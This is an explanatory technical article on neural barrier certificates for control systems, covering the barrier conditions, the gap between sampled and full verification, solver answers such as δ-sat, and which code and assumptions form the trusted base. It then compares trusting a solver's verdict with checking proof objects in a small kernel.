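# Learned safety certificates: who checks them and what must still be trusted

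## What a learned safety certificate claims and what must be trusted

A learned safety certificate is a function, usually a neural network, meant to prove that a controlled system never reaches a dangerous state. The system might be a drone, a walking robot or the steering of a car. Tests and simulations show only that the system behaved well on the runs somebody tried. A certificate has to satisfy a few inequalities, and if they hold at every state where the theory requires them, no dangerous run exists. But training produces functions that are only approximately right, and an inequality that holds at almost every state does not complete the proof. Any assurance therefore has to come from checking the trained function, and it depends on everything that check relies on.

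For more than a century, control theorists have used certificates called Lyapunov functions. These are energy-like quantities that fall along every motion of a system, which proves that the system settles down. They were hard to find. Engineers designed them by hand or, for systems with polynomial equations, searched for them with numerical optimisation that scales poorly to many dimensions. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys the newer practice of training a neural network as the certificate, often together with the controller. It lists applications including walking robots, quadrotors in turbulent air and groups of more than 1,000 agents. It describes the learned functions as "approximate" certificates.

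### The barrier conditions

A dynamical system is a set of states and a rule for how the state changes over time. A state x is a list of numbers that describes the system at one instant, such as position, speed and heading. In continuous time, the rule gives the state's rate of change, ẋ, as a function of the state and a control input, such as a steering angle. When a controller sets the input based on the current state, the system becomes a closed loop, ẋ = f(x), and the starting state alone determines the whole trajectory. The starting set contains the states in which the system may begin, and the unsafe set contains the states it must never enter. The system is safe if no trajectory from the starting set ever reaches the unsafe set.

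A barrier certificate answers this question without following any trajectory. It is a smooth function B that assigns one number to each state. Its rate of change along the motion, the Lie derivative, is Ḃ(x) = ∇B(x) · f(x), which depends on the current state and on nothing that happens later. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use these conditions:

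1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the starting set.
2. B(x) > 0 for every x in the unsafe set.
3. Ḃ(x) < 0 for every x in the domain with B(x) = 0.

The argument that they imply safety takes a few lines. Suppose that a trajectory x(t) begins in the starting set and is in the unsafe set at some time T. Then B(x(0)) ≤ 0 by condition 1, and B(x(T)) > 0 by condition 2. Since B(x(t)) varies continuously with time, there is a last moment s before T at which it equals zero, and from then until T it is positive. A quantity that is zero at s and positive right afterwards cannot be falling at s, so Ḃ(x(s)) ≥ 0. Condition 3 requires Ḃ(x(s)) < 0, which is a contradiction, so no such trajectory exists. *HHLPy* (2022), which presents a verification tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete jumps, contains essentially the same proof with the signs reversed. (Many authors prefer a B that is positive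 on the safe side. Nothing depends on the choice.)

Trajectories can enter the region where B ≤ 0 but cannot leave it. However, designers usually state the conditions over a bounded domain, so the argument no longer applies to a trajectory that leaves that domain. Zhao and colleagues therefore define safety only for motion inside the domain.

Each condition is a proof obligation, an inequality that must hold at every state in a stated region. The method is attractive because it requires proving three static inequalities instead of checking infinitely many trajectories of unlimited length. The regions still contain infinitely many states, so nobody can check them one at a time.

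### The reachability value function

The barrier conditions above take the controller as fixed. Reachability analysis starts one step earlier and asks whether any way of steering could keep the system out of danger. Let l(x) be the signed distance from x to the unsafe set, positive outside the set and negative inside. *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (2024) gives the value function as

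V(x, t) = sup over controls u of [ min over times τ from t to T of l(ξ(τ)) ],

where ξ is the trajectory that leaves x at time t under the control u, and T is the end of the period of interest. For each way of steering, the inner minimum records the closest approach to the unsafe set. The outer supremum then picks the best of these. If V(x, t) is positive, some control keeps the system out of the unsafe set until T. If it is negative, every control fails. At exactly zero the answer depends on whether the edge of the unsafe set counts as unsafe.

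Some systems also face a disturbance such as wind. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) treats this case as a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance, so V ≤ 0 means the disturbance can force the system into the unsafe set whatever the controller does. Unlike B above, V is positive where the system can be kept safe.

The classical way to obtain V is to solve a partial differential equation over the whole state space. A grid with 100 points per axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six, and *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) describes this approach as intractable as the dimension grows. A network that approximates V avoids the grid, but near V = 0 even a small approximation error can flip the sign and make an unsafe state appear safe.

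### From samples to a candidate

To train a network on the barrier conditions, researchers turn them into penalties. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a car that moves at constant speed and has to follow a straight line. The state is the car's distance from the line and its error in heading. The car starts within 1 unit of the line and within π/16 of the right heading, and it is unsafe if it strays more than 5 units or turns more than π/2 away. The method lays a grid of 256 × 256 points over the domain and trains two small networks together, one for the steering and one for B. The loss function adds a penalty for each sampled point in the starting or unsafe set where B has the wrong sign, and for each sampled point near the curve B = 0 where Ḃ is positive. It uses points near the curve because a grid point almost never falls exactly on it. Training stops when the total penalty reaches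 zero.

Training produces a candidate, a function that nobody has yet shown to meet the conditions. Zero loss means that the network met them at the grid points, but it may violate them in between. Zhao and colleagues therefore give the pair of networks to a solver, a program that searches the whole region for a violation or proves that none exists. Their first pair for the car failed this check. They retrained with a small margin on condition 3, so that Ḃ had to be clearly below zero, and the new pair passed. The first pair may still have been valid, because the solver used a piecewise-linear approximation of the network and may have been unable to rule out a violation that did not exist.

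Other groups also distinguish between meeting the conditions at sampled states and meeting them at every state. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) notes that a candidate that satisfies the conditions at every sample may not be valid at every state. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose certificates, then test each proposal on sampled states before verification. They use the test only to reject bad proposals and do not treat a pass as a guarantee.

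How often a candidate fails depends heavily on the problem. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, counted the rounds of training and verification that the existing tool FOSSIL needed. On an eight-dimensional linear system, FOSSIL took 17.4 rounds on average, and two of the ten runs never produced a valid certificate. On a nine-dimensional nonlinear system, the first candidate passed every time.

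Kranzlmüller and colleagues avoid the loop by changing what the loss function measures. Their method computes an enclosure, a set certain to contain every value the network takes on a whole region, and penalises the worst value in that set rather than the network's values at individual points. A loss of zero then proves that the conditions hold everywhere in the region. The method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 test problems. Because no separate check follows, the training code has to be correct, whereas it doesn't have to be when a solver checks the result afterwards.

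Structure in the system can also make finitely many checks sufficient for a proof. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, study monotone systems, in which raising any component of the state never lowers any component of the next state. Traffic networks are an example, since more cars now do not mean fewer cars later. If raising the components of an unsafe state always leaves it unsafe, checks at finitely many boundary points are enough to verify entire cells of the state space. Alavi and colleagues certified an oscillator network with 13,659 states this way, using queries to a simulator and no access to the equations. The samples amount to a proof only if the system is known to be monotone and the simulator is faithful.

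### A fault that a thousand samples can miss

A small example in the plane shows what can go wrong without such help. Let x be a point with polar angle θ, let d = 0.001π, and let the point move with velocity

ẋ = (cos θ − cos d) · x.

The velocity always points along the ray from the origin through x, so θ never changes. Over most of the plane, cos θ is smaller than cos d and the point moves inward. Inside the very thin wedge where |θ| < d, cos θ is larger than cos d and the point moves slowly outward. The starting set is the unit disc, |x| ≤ 1, and the unsafe set is everything at radius 1.1 and beyond. The candidate certificate is B(x) = |x|² − 1.

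Conditions 1 and 2 hold, because B is at most 0 on the disc and at least 0.21 on the unsafe set. Condition 3 depends on the derivative Ḃ(x) = 2|x|²(cos θ − cos d), which equals 2(cos θ − cos d) on the circle B = 0. The derivative is negative on 99.9% of the circle. The condition fails on the remaining 0.1%, where B rises at a rate of at most 2(1 − cos d), or about 0.00001.

A test of the candidate at a thousand random points of the circle misses the fault with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, because each point misses it with probability 0.999. Yet a state that starts at (1, 0) moves outward as e^((1 − cos d)t) and becomes unsafe after ln 1.1 / (1 − cos d), about 19,300 time units. Simulation does not help much either. Even from (1, 0), the worst starting point, the state has only reached radius 1.05 after 10,000 time units, so a run of that length looks safe from every starting point.

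This system has no control input, so with l(x) = 1.1 − |x|, the value function at (1, 0) is the smallest l along the trajectory. That value is about +0.049 over a horizon of 10,000 time units and about −0.004 over 20,000, so a positive value guarantees safety only up to the horizon used to compute it.

Further training cannot fix this candidate, because the system is unsafe and no function satisfies all three conditions. A sound solver would reject any function the network learned. More samples would be more likely to reveal the fault, but for any fixed number of samples, a small enough fault can still be missed. If d were ten times smaller, a thousand random points would miss the fault with probability 0.90. Sampling can show how large the faulty share probably is, but not that the system is safe.

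The fault would be just as hard to find if it acted fast enough to matter in a real machine. Multiplying the velocity by 100,000 leaves the wedge exactly as thin and as hard to hit at random, but the state at (1, 0) then becomes unsafe in about 0.2 time units.

### The trusted base

If a solver searches the whole region and reports no violation, the sampling gap is gone, but the claim that the machine is safe could still be false. The trusted base is all the code, hardware, definitions and assumptions whose failure could make an accepted safety claim false. The notion comes from computer security. According to *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), Rushby introduced the trusted computing base in 1981 as the subset of components on whose correct behaviour the security of the whole system depends. For verified software, the paper repeats Kumar's division of the trusted base into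 formal models of components (such as a processor), components that have no formal model (such as an operating system) and the tools that check the proofs. A learned certificate needs a somewhat more detailed list.

| Layer | What has to be right | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | The conditions imply safety | The published version has ≤ where the proof needs < |
| Specification | The equations, starting set and unsafe set describe the real system | The model leaves out wind |
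| Solver or checker | Its verdict is correct | A bug makes it skip part of the region |
| Arithmetic | Rounding never changes the sign of an inequality | A tiny positive Ḃ rounds to zero |
| Network file | The machine runs the same weights that the check covered | Someone installs a retrained controller |
| Runtime | The software evaluates the network as the proof assumes | A faster library computes slightly different outputs |
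| Hardware | Processor, sensors and actuators work as modelled | A sensor reports the wrong heading |

Even the theorem, which looks like the safest of these layers, can be misstated in print. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate, 2020) gives condition 3 as Ḃ ≤ 0. Its solver therefore looks for states with B = 0 and Ḃ > 0. Finding none proves only that Ḃ ≤ 0 wherever B = 0, which does not guarantee safety. For example, suppose a point moves right along a line at speed 1, with B(x) = x³, a starting set from −2 to −1, and an unsafe set from 1 onwards. B is negative on the starting set and positive on the unsafe set, and its only zero is at x = 0, where Ḃ = 3x² = 0. All the conditions hold in their weak form, but a point that starts at −1 reaches the unsafe set two time units later.

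This may not have invalidated any of the certificates Peruffo and colleagues found, since their training pushes Ḃ below zero, but the solver's check does not rule out the bad case. One standard repair is to make the inequality strict, as Cao and colleagues do. They also used Lean, a proof assistant that passes every proof through a small checking program, to check the proof that their conditions imply safety. The other standard repair is to keep the weak inequality but require it at more states. Dawson and colleagues require Ḃ ≤ −α(B) throughout the state space, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The function x³ fails this test.

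A proof cannot correct a mistake in the specification. If the equations omit something that matters, even a flawless proof does not show that the real machine is safe. Sometimes no equations are available. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025) notes that evaluating Ḃ requires complete knowledge of the dynamics, which may be impractical, and instead learns the certificate from observed trajectories.

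Solvers are complicated programs, and their answers need careful reading. Some can return δ-sat, for instance, which means that a slightly loosened version of the query has a solution. The original obligation is then still undecided. Numerical error is another problem. The tool in *Pegasus* (2020) searches for barrier certificates by numerical optimisation, and inaccuracies in the underlying numerical solvers often affect the results. In the disc example, 16-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds cos d, about 0.999995, to exactly 1, and the computed Ḃ is then never positive. A check of the weak condition Ḃ ≤ 0 would pass the disc and so accept an unsafe system. A check of the strict condition would still reject it, because the computed Ḃ is exactly zero around θ = 0.

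The table omits training code because a badly trained network only wastes time, as long as a later check covers every state. This is why Peruffo and colleagues can say that their learner does not need to be sound. The disagreement is about the check, and there are three main views. The first is that a solver's verdict is enough, so a candidate is a certificate if a sound solver finds no state that violates an obligation. The second is that solvers are too complex to trust on their own, so each verdict should come with a proof object, which is data that a small proof checker can confirm without repeating the search. The third is that many systems are too large or too poorly understood for either approach, so the check should measure a failure rate and state a confidence that the true rate is no higher than some bound.

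## The view that a solver's verdict is enough

The case for accepting a sound solver's verdict is that the solver checks the function itself, so nobody has to know how the function was produced. Even if the training data was poor or the optimiser stopped too early, a finding of no violation still covers every state. A sound solver can time out or reject a valid function, which wastes computing time but doesn't let an unsafe system through.

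Relying on a solver also makes trust easier to establish. The same solver checks every candidate for every system, so engineers can examine one general-purpose program instead of every training run. A failed check often also gives them a specific state at which the candidate breaks a condition, which they can work with. In *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023) build their method on this division of labour between training and checking, and write that its correctness "hinges upon the soundness of the verification engine".

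### The loop between learner and solver

Edwards and colleagues build on the tool FOSSIL, which alternates between training and checking:

1. The learner trains the certificate network, together with a controller if the system needs one, on sampled states. The loss function penalises violations of the three barrier conditions, as in the car example.
2. A translator turns the networks into formulas. Training often leaves tiny coefficients, around 10⁻⁸, which can slow the solver down, so the translator rounds them.
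3. The solver receives the negation of the three conditions. It searches for a state that is in the starting set with B > 0, or in the unsafe set with B ≤ 0, or on the zero level with Ḃ ≥ 0.
4. If no such state exists, the loop ends and the candidate is a certificate. Otherwise the solver returns one such state, a counterexample.
5. One extra point would hardly change the training, so the program adds a random cloud of points around the counterexample. It also follows the gradient from there towards states where the violation is worse. The learner retrains on the enlarged set, and the loop goes back to step 2.

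The rounding in step 2 does not weaken the proof, because the solver checks the rounded formulas. If the translator also rounds the controller, the machine must run the rounded version for the proof to apply.

This loop would never end on the disc example from the previous section, which has no valid certificate. The solver would reject |x|² − 1 by returning a state such as (1, 0), the learner would bend the zero level around that state, and the solver would then reject the next candidate too. But a loop that keeps running is not evidence that a system is unsafe, since Edwards and colleagues point out that their procedure may fail to terminate even when the candidate is valid. This can happen because of the answers that solvers can give.

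### What unsat, sat and δ-sat establish

An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") takes a formula and looks for values of its variables that make it true. To prove that a condition always holds, one therefore asks for a case in which it fails. Edwards and colleagues give the example

g(x) = tanh(2 − 2x) − 3 tanh(1 − x) + 3/2,

which is in effect a tiny neural network. Is g ever negative for x ≥ 0? The solver answers unsat, short for unsatisfiable, which means that no such x exists. (One can confirm this by hand: g rises with x, so its smallest value on that range is g(0), about 0.18.) For a barrier candidate, unsat proves the obligation and sat refutes the candidate.

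The possible answers depend on the functions in the query. If the query contains only polynomials, the solver Z3 can divide the state space into finitely many cells on which no polynomial changes sign, then test one point in each cell. Given enough time, it always answers unsat or sat. This method does not work for sines, exponentials or tanh, so researchers often use dReal for these. It answers either unsat or δ-sat, for a tolerance δ that the user sets. An unsat from dReal is as conclusive as one from Z3, but δ-sat means only that a loosened version of the query has a solution.

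In the disc example, a violation of condition 3 is a state with B = 0 and Ḃ ≥ 0. The loosened query accepts any state with |B| ≤ δ and Ḃ ≥ −δ. With δ = 0.001, dReal returns δ-sat because the disc has a real violation. If the velocity is changed to (cos θ − 1.0001) · x, every point except the origin moves inward and the system is safe. On the circle, Ḃ is then at most −0.0002, which is still greater than −0.001, so the loosened query has a solution and dReal may return δ-sat again. A δ-sat answer therefore doesn't show whether the system is safe.

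Reducing δ to 0.0001 distinguishes the two systems. The solver then returns unsat for the changed system, because Ḃ stays below −0.00019 wherever |B| ≤ 0.0001. For the original disc, it returns δ-sat for every δ. That result alone does not refute the original condition; refuting it requires evaluating it at a specific state. At (1, 0), B is exactly zero and Ḃ is positive, so the condition fails.

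Condition 1 is harder to confirm because the candidate |x|² − 1 equals zero along the whole edge of the starting set. The loosened query therefore has a solution for every δ, so dReal may never confirm the condition even though it holds, and the loop can run forever on a valid candidate. Replacing the candidate with |x|² − 1.05 fixes this, since B is then at most −0.05 on the starting set and at least 0.16 on the unsafe set.

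### Tolerances and margins

Numerical checks often allow very small violations because floating-point arithmetic produces small errors. In the disc example, Ḃ reaches at most 0.00000987 on the circle, so a check that treats any violation below 0.00001 as rounding error passes every state on the circle and accepts a false certificate. Multiplying B by 1,000 would leave its zero level unchanged but raise the largest violation to 0.00987, which the same check would catch. The result of a check with a fixed tolerance therefore depends on the scale of B, which is arbitrary and unrelated to how dangerous the system is.

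Requiring a safety margin fixes this. If a check tolerates errors up to ε and the designer requires Ḃ ≤ −m instead of Ḃ < 0, any function that passes satisfies Ḃ ≤ ε − m, which is negative when m > ε. With m = 0.00002 and ε = 0.00001, the disc fails the check, as it should. Margins also help valid candidates pass. If Ḃ stays below −δ throughout the band |B| ≤ δ, the loosened query for condition 3 has no solution and dReal must return unsat.

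Requiring a margin rejects some valid certificates. The safe variant of the disc, where Ḃ reaches −0.0002, does not meet a margin of 0.001. Scaling B up by a factor of ten would make it meet the margin, but rounding errors grow with the numbers, so the certificate would be no better protected against them. The size of Ḃ is at most the steepness of B times the speed of the system, so where the system moves slowly, such as near a resting point, only a steep B can meet the margin. The designer may have to move the zero level away from such states and give up part of the region that could have been certified. A barely safe system may have no certificate with the required margin.

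### The linear pieces of a ReLU network

Many certificate networks use the ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs through and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is linear on each of up to 2^N polyhedral pieces of the state space, where N is the number of neurons. B has a kink where the pieces meet and no derivative there, so condition 3 is undefined at those points. Some earlier methods simply assigned a derivative at the kinks. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, object that this lacks rigour and replace condition 3 with one that needs no derivative at the kinks.

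On a piece where B(x) = w · x + b, their condition, in the sign convention used here, is that w · f(x) ≤ 0 at every state of the piece with B(x) = 0. The condition must hold on every piece that the zero level properly crosses, but not on pieces that it only touches at a corner. They prove, under mild assumptions on B, that trajectories can never leave the region B ≤ 0 if and only if this condition holds. The weak inequality failed for x³ in the previous section because the slope of x³ is zero where the function crosses zero. It is enough here because a linear piece that crosses zero cannot have zero slope.

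To list the relevant pieces, the program takes one state with B positive and one with B negative and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it finds a piece that the zero level crosses. It then moves to neighbouring pieces through every face that the zero level crosses, and stops when it finds no new pieces. For n pieces, Ren and colleagues need to examine at most n, while an earlier exact method had to examine every combination of pieces that meet, which can be up to 2ⁿ − 1.

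On each piece, a numerical optimiser first looks for a state where w · f(x) is positive. Any such state refutes the candidate, even if it is not the worst one. For a nonlinear system, finding none does not prove that none exists, because the optimiser may have missed one. The program then passes the piece to dReal, and the candidate counts as verified only if dReal returns unsat on every piece. For a linear system, the optimisation is a linear programming problem, and standard methods can find its true optimum, so the program skips dReal.

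### Bounding whole regions at once

Networks with smooth activations such as tanh have no linear pieces to list. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) and computes bounds that hold throughout each simplex. Its certificates are control barrier functions, which show that at every state in the certified region some permitted input keeps the system inside. FOSSIL checks a specific controller instead, because SMT solvers scale poorly when they must determine whether a suitable input exists at every state.

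The bounds start with the activation function. Over a limited range of inputs, two straight lines enclose tanh from below and above. Passing these lines through the network layer by layer gives one linear function below B and another above it. The rate of change is harder, because it multiplies the gradient of B by the velocity, and the gradient is itself a product of terms from each layer. For a product ab with a ≥ a₀ and b ≥ b₀, the inequality (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0 rearranges to

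ab ≥ a₀b + b₀a − a₀b₀,

and the right-hand side is linear in a and b. This is a McCormick relaxation. For the system's equations, the program uses a first-order Taylor expansion with a guaranteed bound on the remainder. The final result is a linear function that lies below the quantity that has to be non-negative. A linear function on a simplex takes its smallest value at a corner, so finitely many corners settle the whole simplex.

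If the lower bound is high enough, the simplex passes. If the corresponding upper bound shows a violation, the candidate is invalid. Otherwise the bounds are too loose to decide, and the program cuts the simplex across its longest edge and checks each half. Vertovec and colleagues found that most cuts happened where B or the left-hand side of the derivative condition was close to zero, which is another reason to train with a margin.

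Repeated halving finds the fault in the disc quickly. On the upper half of the circle, Ḃ decreases as θ grows from 0 to π, so its values at the two ends of an arc are exact bounds. The arc next to θ = 0 remains undecided until it is shorter than d. This takes ten halvings, since π/1,024 is less than 0.001π. Ḃ is then positive on the entire arc, which refutes the candidate. If the wedge were ten times thinner, it would take fourteen halvings.

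### Training until the loss is the proof

The set-based training of Kranzlmüller and colleagues puts the same kind of bound into the loss function and so needs no solver afterwards. Condition 3 is the hard part because it applies only on the zero level, which moves with every update. At each step their program splits the state space and discards every part where its bounds on B exclude zero, so the remaining parts are certain to cover the zero level. For each remaining part, it encloses all possible gradients and all possible velocities, multiplies the two sets, and penalises the largest possible Ḃ plus a small constant. A loss of zero therefore means that Ḃ stays below zero by a margin of at least that constant.

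For monotone systems, Alavi and colleagues use a loss that takes less computation and proves the certificate valid when it reaches zero. They make the network monotone too, so B is largest at the upper corner of each cell and the loss can be computed from corner values alone. If the loss stalls above zero, the program refines the cells and restarts training, and it may stop without finding a certificate.

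### Checking only the states ahead

All of these methods cover the whole state space, although a machine visits only a tiny part of it. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore move the check to run time. They compare how much work it takes to cover the whole space with a grid and to cover one trajectory. If 100 grid points are enough for each axis of a six-dimensional cube, the cube needs a trillion points, while a path as long as one side needs about 100.

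Their monitor observes the system at regular intervals and computes a region certain to contain every state the system can reach within a chosen horizon, using a model of the system and known limits on the control inputs. It doesn't need access to the controller. If this region touches the unsafe set, the monitor finds the nearby linear pieces of the ReLU certificate that lie on the zero level and checks the barrier conditions there. A violation triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

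Each check must cover two observation intervals plus the time the fail-safe needs to act, so that the warning arrives early enough. The check itself may take up to one interval, and its result has to remain valid until the next result arrives, one interval later. Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive verdict is sound if every check finishes within one interval. They acknowledge that the fail-safe may still come too late if the system is already close to the edge of the certified region.

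### The 2025 and 2026 experiments

Some published tests run a checker on researchers' candidate certificates, and others count training runs that ended in a proof.

| Work | Method | Dimensions | Outcome | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Exact linear pieces | 2, 3, 4 and 6 | 17 of 24 candidates verified, 7 falsified | 3.89 to 31,112.56 s |
| Vertovec and colleagues | Linear bounds | 2 upwards, including a 4-dimensional cart-pole | 6 of 6 candidates verified | 1.66 to 2,146.84 s |
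| Henzinger and colleagues | Exact check in advance, for comparison with their monitor | 6 | 2 of 4 candidates verified, 1 falsified, 1 timed out | 6.03 s to over 2 hours |
| Kranzlmüller and colleagues | Zero loss on enclosures | 2 to 9 | 130 of 130 training runs ended in a proof | 0.5 to 19.0 s on average |
| Alavi and colleagues | Zero loss on monotone systems | 2 to 13,659 | Largest system certified | 787.1 s on average for the largest |

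The best evidence that checking matters comes from Ren and colleagues, who found that seven of their 24 trained candidates (29%) were wrong. Six of the 13 networks with two hidden layers failed, as did one of the 11 with a single hidden layer. These shares are not a general failure rate, because the researchers chose the networks. The failures also do not mean that the four systems were unsafe, because other candidates passed for each system. The earlier exact method verified only five of the 24 candidates and returned "unknown" or ran out of memory on the rest.

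Their running times show how quickly exact methods become impractical as the system's dimension or the network's size grows. A certificate with 32 neurons took 4 seconds in two dimensions, while one with only 20 neurons took five and a half hours in six dimensions. On the four-dimensional system, going from 16 neurons to 48 in a single layer raised the time from about 10 seconds to almost three hours.

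Linear bounds are much faster than dReal on the networks where the two have been compared directly. Vertovec and colleagues also ran dReal on four of their six tanh networks. dReal took 635 seconds on a network that linear bounds verified in 1.66 seconds, and 1,820 seconds on one that linear bounds verified in 5.83. It timed out on the other two, including one with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons that linear bounds verified in 145 seconds. The experiments ran on an old consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory. But the hardest case needed over three million regions, compared with 1,432 for the easiest. And since all six candidates were valid, the experiment does not test how well the method finds faults.

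Kranzlmüller and colleagues had a perfect score, but for every system with more than three dimensions they used a network with a single linear layer and no activation function, so the certificate was a flat plane. When they tried networks with nonlinear layers on the four-dimensional system, between 30% and 90% of runs succeeded, depending on the network and on how finely the program split the space. A flat certificate failed every time on a two-dimensional system with exponential and trigonometric terms. The perfect score therefore shows that some nine-dimensional problems are easy, but it is little evidence that the method works on those that need a curved certificate. FOSSIL, for comparison, succeeded in 70% of runs on the six-dimensional linear system.

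Only the monotone method reaches thousands of dimensions. Besides the oscillator network, Alavi and colleagues used it to certify a traffic model with 1,000 states, which took 542 seconds and 151,001 simulator queries. On a family of population models, a counterexample-guided method took 47.5 seconds in two dimensions and did not converge within 12 hours in three. The comparison favours the monotone method because every benchmark is monotone, but it still shows how much slower a general method can be than one that uses the known structure of the problem.

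Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another in orbit, with three position and three velocity variables. Checking ahead took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the controller acted every 100 milliseconds. But the soundness proof requires every check to be fast enough, and an average doesn't show that. The monitor reported violations in the certificate for which the check done in advance had timed out. For another invalid certificate, it flagged 5 of 323 runs with a 4-second horizon and 181 with a 20-second horizon. An invalid certificate may therefore be good enough for the states that a run visits, but with the longer horizon more than half of the runs would have triggered the fail-safe.

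### What this view trusts

Anyone who accepts a verdict of "no violation" without a proof object trusts the whole solver. In the exact method for ReLU networks, this includes the code that lists the linear pieces. A violation on a missing piece goes unnoticed, and the list is guaranteed to be complete only if the zero level is connected. In methods that use linear bounds, it includes a separate set of formulas for each activation function and its derivative. Stricter rechecks can measure how often solvers accept false certificates in practice.

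Accepting a solver's verdict also means trusting its arithmetic. Bounds computed in floating point are strictly valid only if the program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, or if the margin is larger than the accumulated error. Ren and colleagues use linear-programming solvers without dReal on their four-dimensional system, and these solvers normally have small tolerances of their own.

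Finally, relying on the solver's verdict means trusting the translation into its input format. Another program builds the solver's formulas from the network weights, the equations of motion and the descriptions of the starting and unsafe sets. If that program drops a term or reverses a sign, the solver can give a correct answer about the wrong function.

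## The view that only a small proof checker should be trusted

Most of a solver's code exists to make the search fast. Researchers in formal methods have long argued that nobody needs to trust this code, however complicated it gets, if the solver also outputs evidence that a much simpler program can check. A bug in the search may then waste time or produce bad evidence, which the simpler program rejects.

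The safe variant of the disc, where the velocity is (cos θ − 1.0001) · x, shows how different searching and checking can be. Condition 3 requires Ḃ < 0 on the unit circle. Write a point of the circle as (u, v), so that u = cos θ and u² + v² = 1. Then

−Ḃ = 2(1.0001 − u) = (1 − u)² + v² + 0.0002.

The second equality follows from expanding the square and replacing u² + v² with 1. Squares are never negative, so −Ḃ is at least 0.0002 and the condition holds at every point of the circle. For a harder system, finding such an identity can take heavy numerical optimisation, but checking it still takes only algebra. If rounding errors in the search produce a false identity, the two sides don't match and the checker rejects it. For the original, unsafe disc, the same steps leave a constant of about −0.00001 instead of 0.0002, so they don't prove that the condition holds.

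In Rushby's terms, the optimiser drops out of the trusted computing base, and a program that expands polynomials takes its place.

### Evidence that others can check

McConnell and colleagues use the term certifying algorithm for a program that returns a witness with each answer, so that the user can easily check that answer. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21, and adds that 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. Division shows that 21 divides both numbers. The equation shows that any number that divides both must also divide 21, so no common divisor is larger. The user doesn't need to know which algorithm the program ran, but does need to understand why the witness shows that the answer is right.

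A solver's claim that no solution exists is much harder to check than a solution it finds. Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a solver to find out whether one can colour the numbers from 1 to n red and blue so that no three numbers of the same colour satisfy a² + b² = c². For n = 7,824 the solver found a colouring, which can be checked directly. For n = 7,825 it found none, but a bug in the solver could have produced the same result. They therefore developed a proof format that let other programs check that the search had covered every case. Barrier certificates likewise need a proof when a solver reports that no state violates a condition, whereas a reported violation can be checked directly.

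Solvers for propositional logic often write such proofs as a list of clauses, which are statements that at least one of several conditions holds. Take a ReLU network with two neurons, and let p mean that the first neuron is active and q that the second is. Suppose that separate calculations have ruled out a violation in each of the four combinations. Any violation would then have to satisfy four clauses:

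- p or q
- p or not q
- not p or q
- not p or not q

The solver's proof that no violation exists has two lines, "p" and "contradiction". To check the first line, the checker assumes not p. The first clause then forces q and the second forces not q, so the assumption fails and p must hold. With p added to the clauses, the third clause forces q and the fourth forces not q, which confirms the second line. The checker only follows clauses that have a single possibility left, so it never has to guess which case to try. Each step eliminates a variable, so the checker always finishes.

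This method is called reverse unit propagation, and the solver Z3 has used it for its proofs since 2022. In *Verifying Z3 RUP Proofs with the Interactive Theorem Provers Coq/Rocq and Agda*, Bryant, Lawrence and colleagues develop a checker for these proofs, for use on railway control systems. Their correctness proof so far covers only propositional formulas already in clause form. In the example above, it would not cover the four calculations about the neurons, which need separate evidence, such as the Farkas proofs that some neural-network verifiers output.

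A record of random tests cannot serve as a proof object. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, makes this point about proofs that depend on coin tosses. The person who tosses the coins may be convinced, but a reader of the results cannot tell whether they are fake. A drone manufacturer's record of ten thousand successful simulations has the same weakness, so a sceptical customer would have to run new ones.

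### Stored proofs and protected theorems

In 1970, the Dutch mathematician de Bruijn described Automath, an early proof-checking system in which a person wrote out a proof in full and the computer checked every step. Ringer and colleagues trace two rules to this work. The de Bruijn principle is that a proof checker should be as small and simple as possible. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces proof objects that a small kernel can verify.

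Writing out every step of a proof is laborious, and in the early 1970s Milner looked for a compromise between this and full automation. In his LCF systems, users write tactics, which are programs that look for proof steps. To guard against faulty tactics, he designed a programming language, ML, and made theorems a protected data type in it. The type checker ensures that a program can create a value of this type only by calling one of a few functions, each of which implements an axiom or a rule of inference. One such function takes the theorems "A" and "A implies B" and returns the theorem "B". A faulty tactic can therefore fail or run forever, but it cannot create a false theorem.

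Users can therefore extend such a system freely. In *A Mizar Mode for HOL*, Harrison added a more readable way to write proofs in the prover HOL, and every proof written that way still reduces to the same simple rules.

Coq and Agda store complete proof objects on disk, so a different program can check them years later. Provers closer to LCF, such as HOL Light and Isabelle, check each step as it happens and normally keep no full record. Anyone who accepts their theorems also trusts the ML system that ran them, and Pollack notes that the argument for trusting these theorems relies on non-trivial properties of the language's type system. To check the result, a customer has to rerun the whole development or ask for an exported proof. Pollack argues that a cryptographic signature stating that some prover has accepted the theorem is not enough, because a checker should accept a theorem only after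 checking a proof of it.

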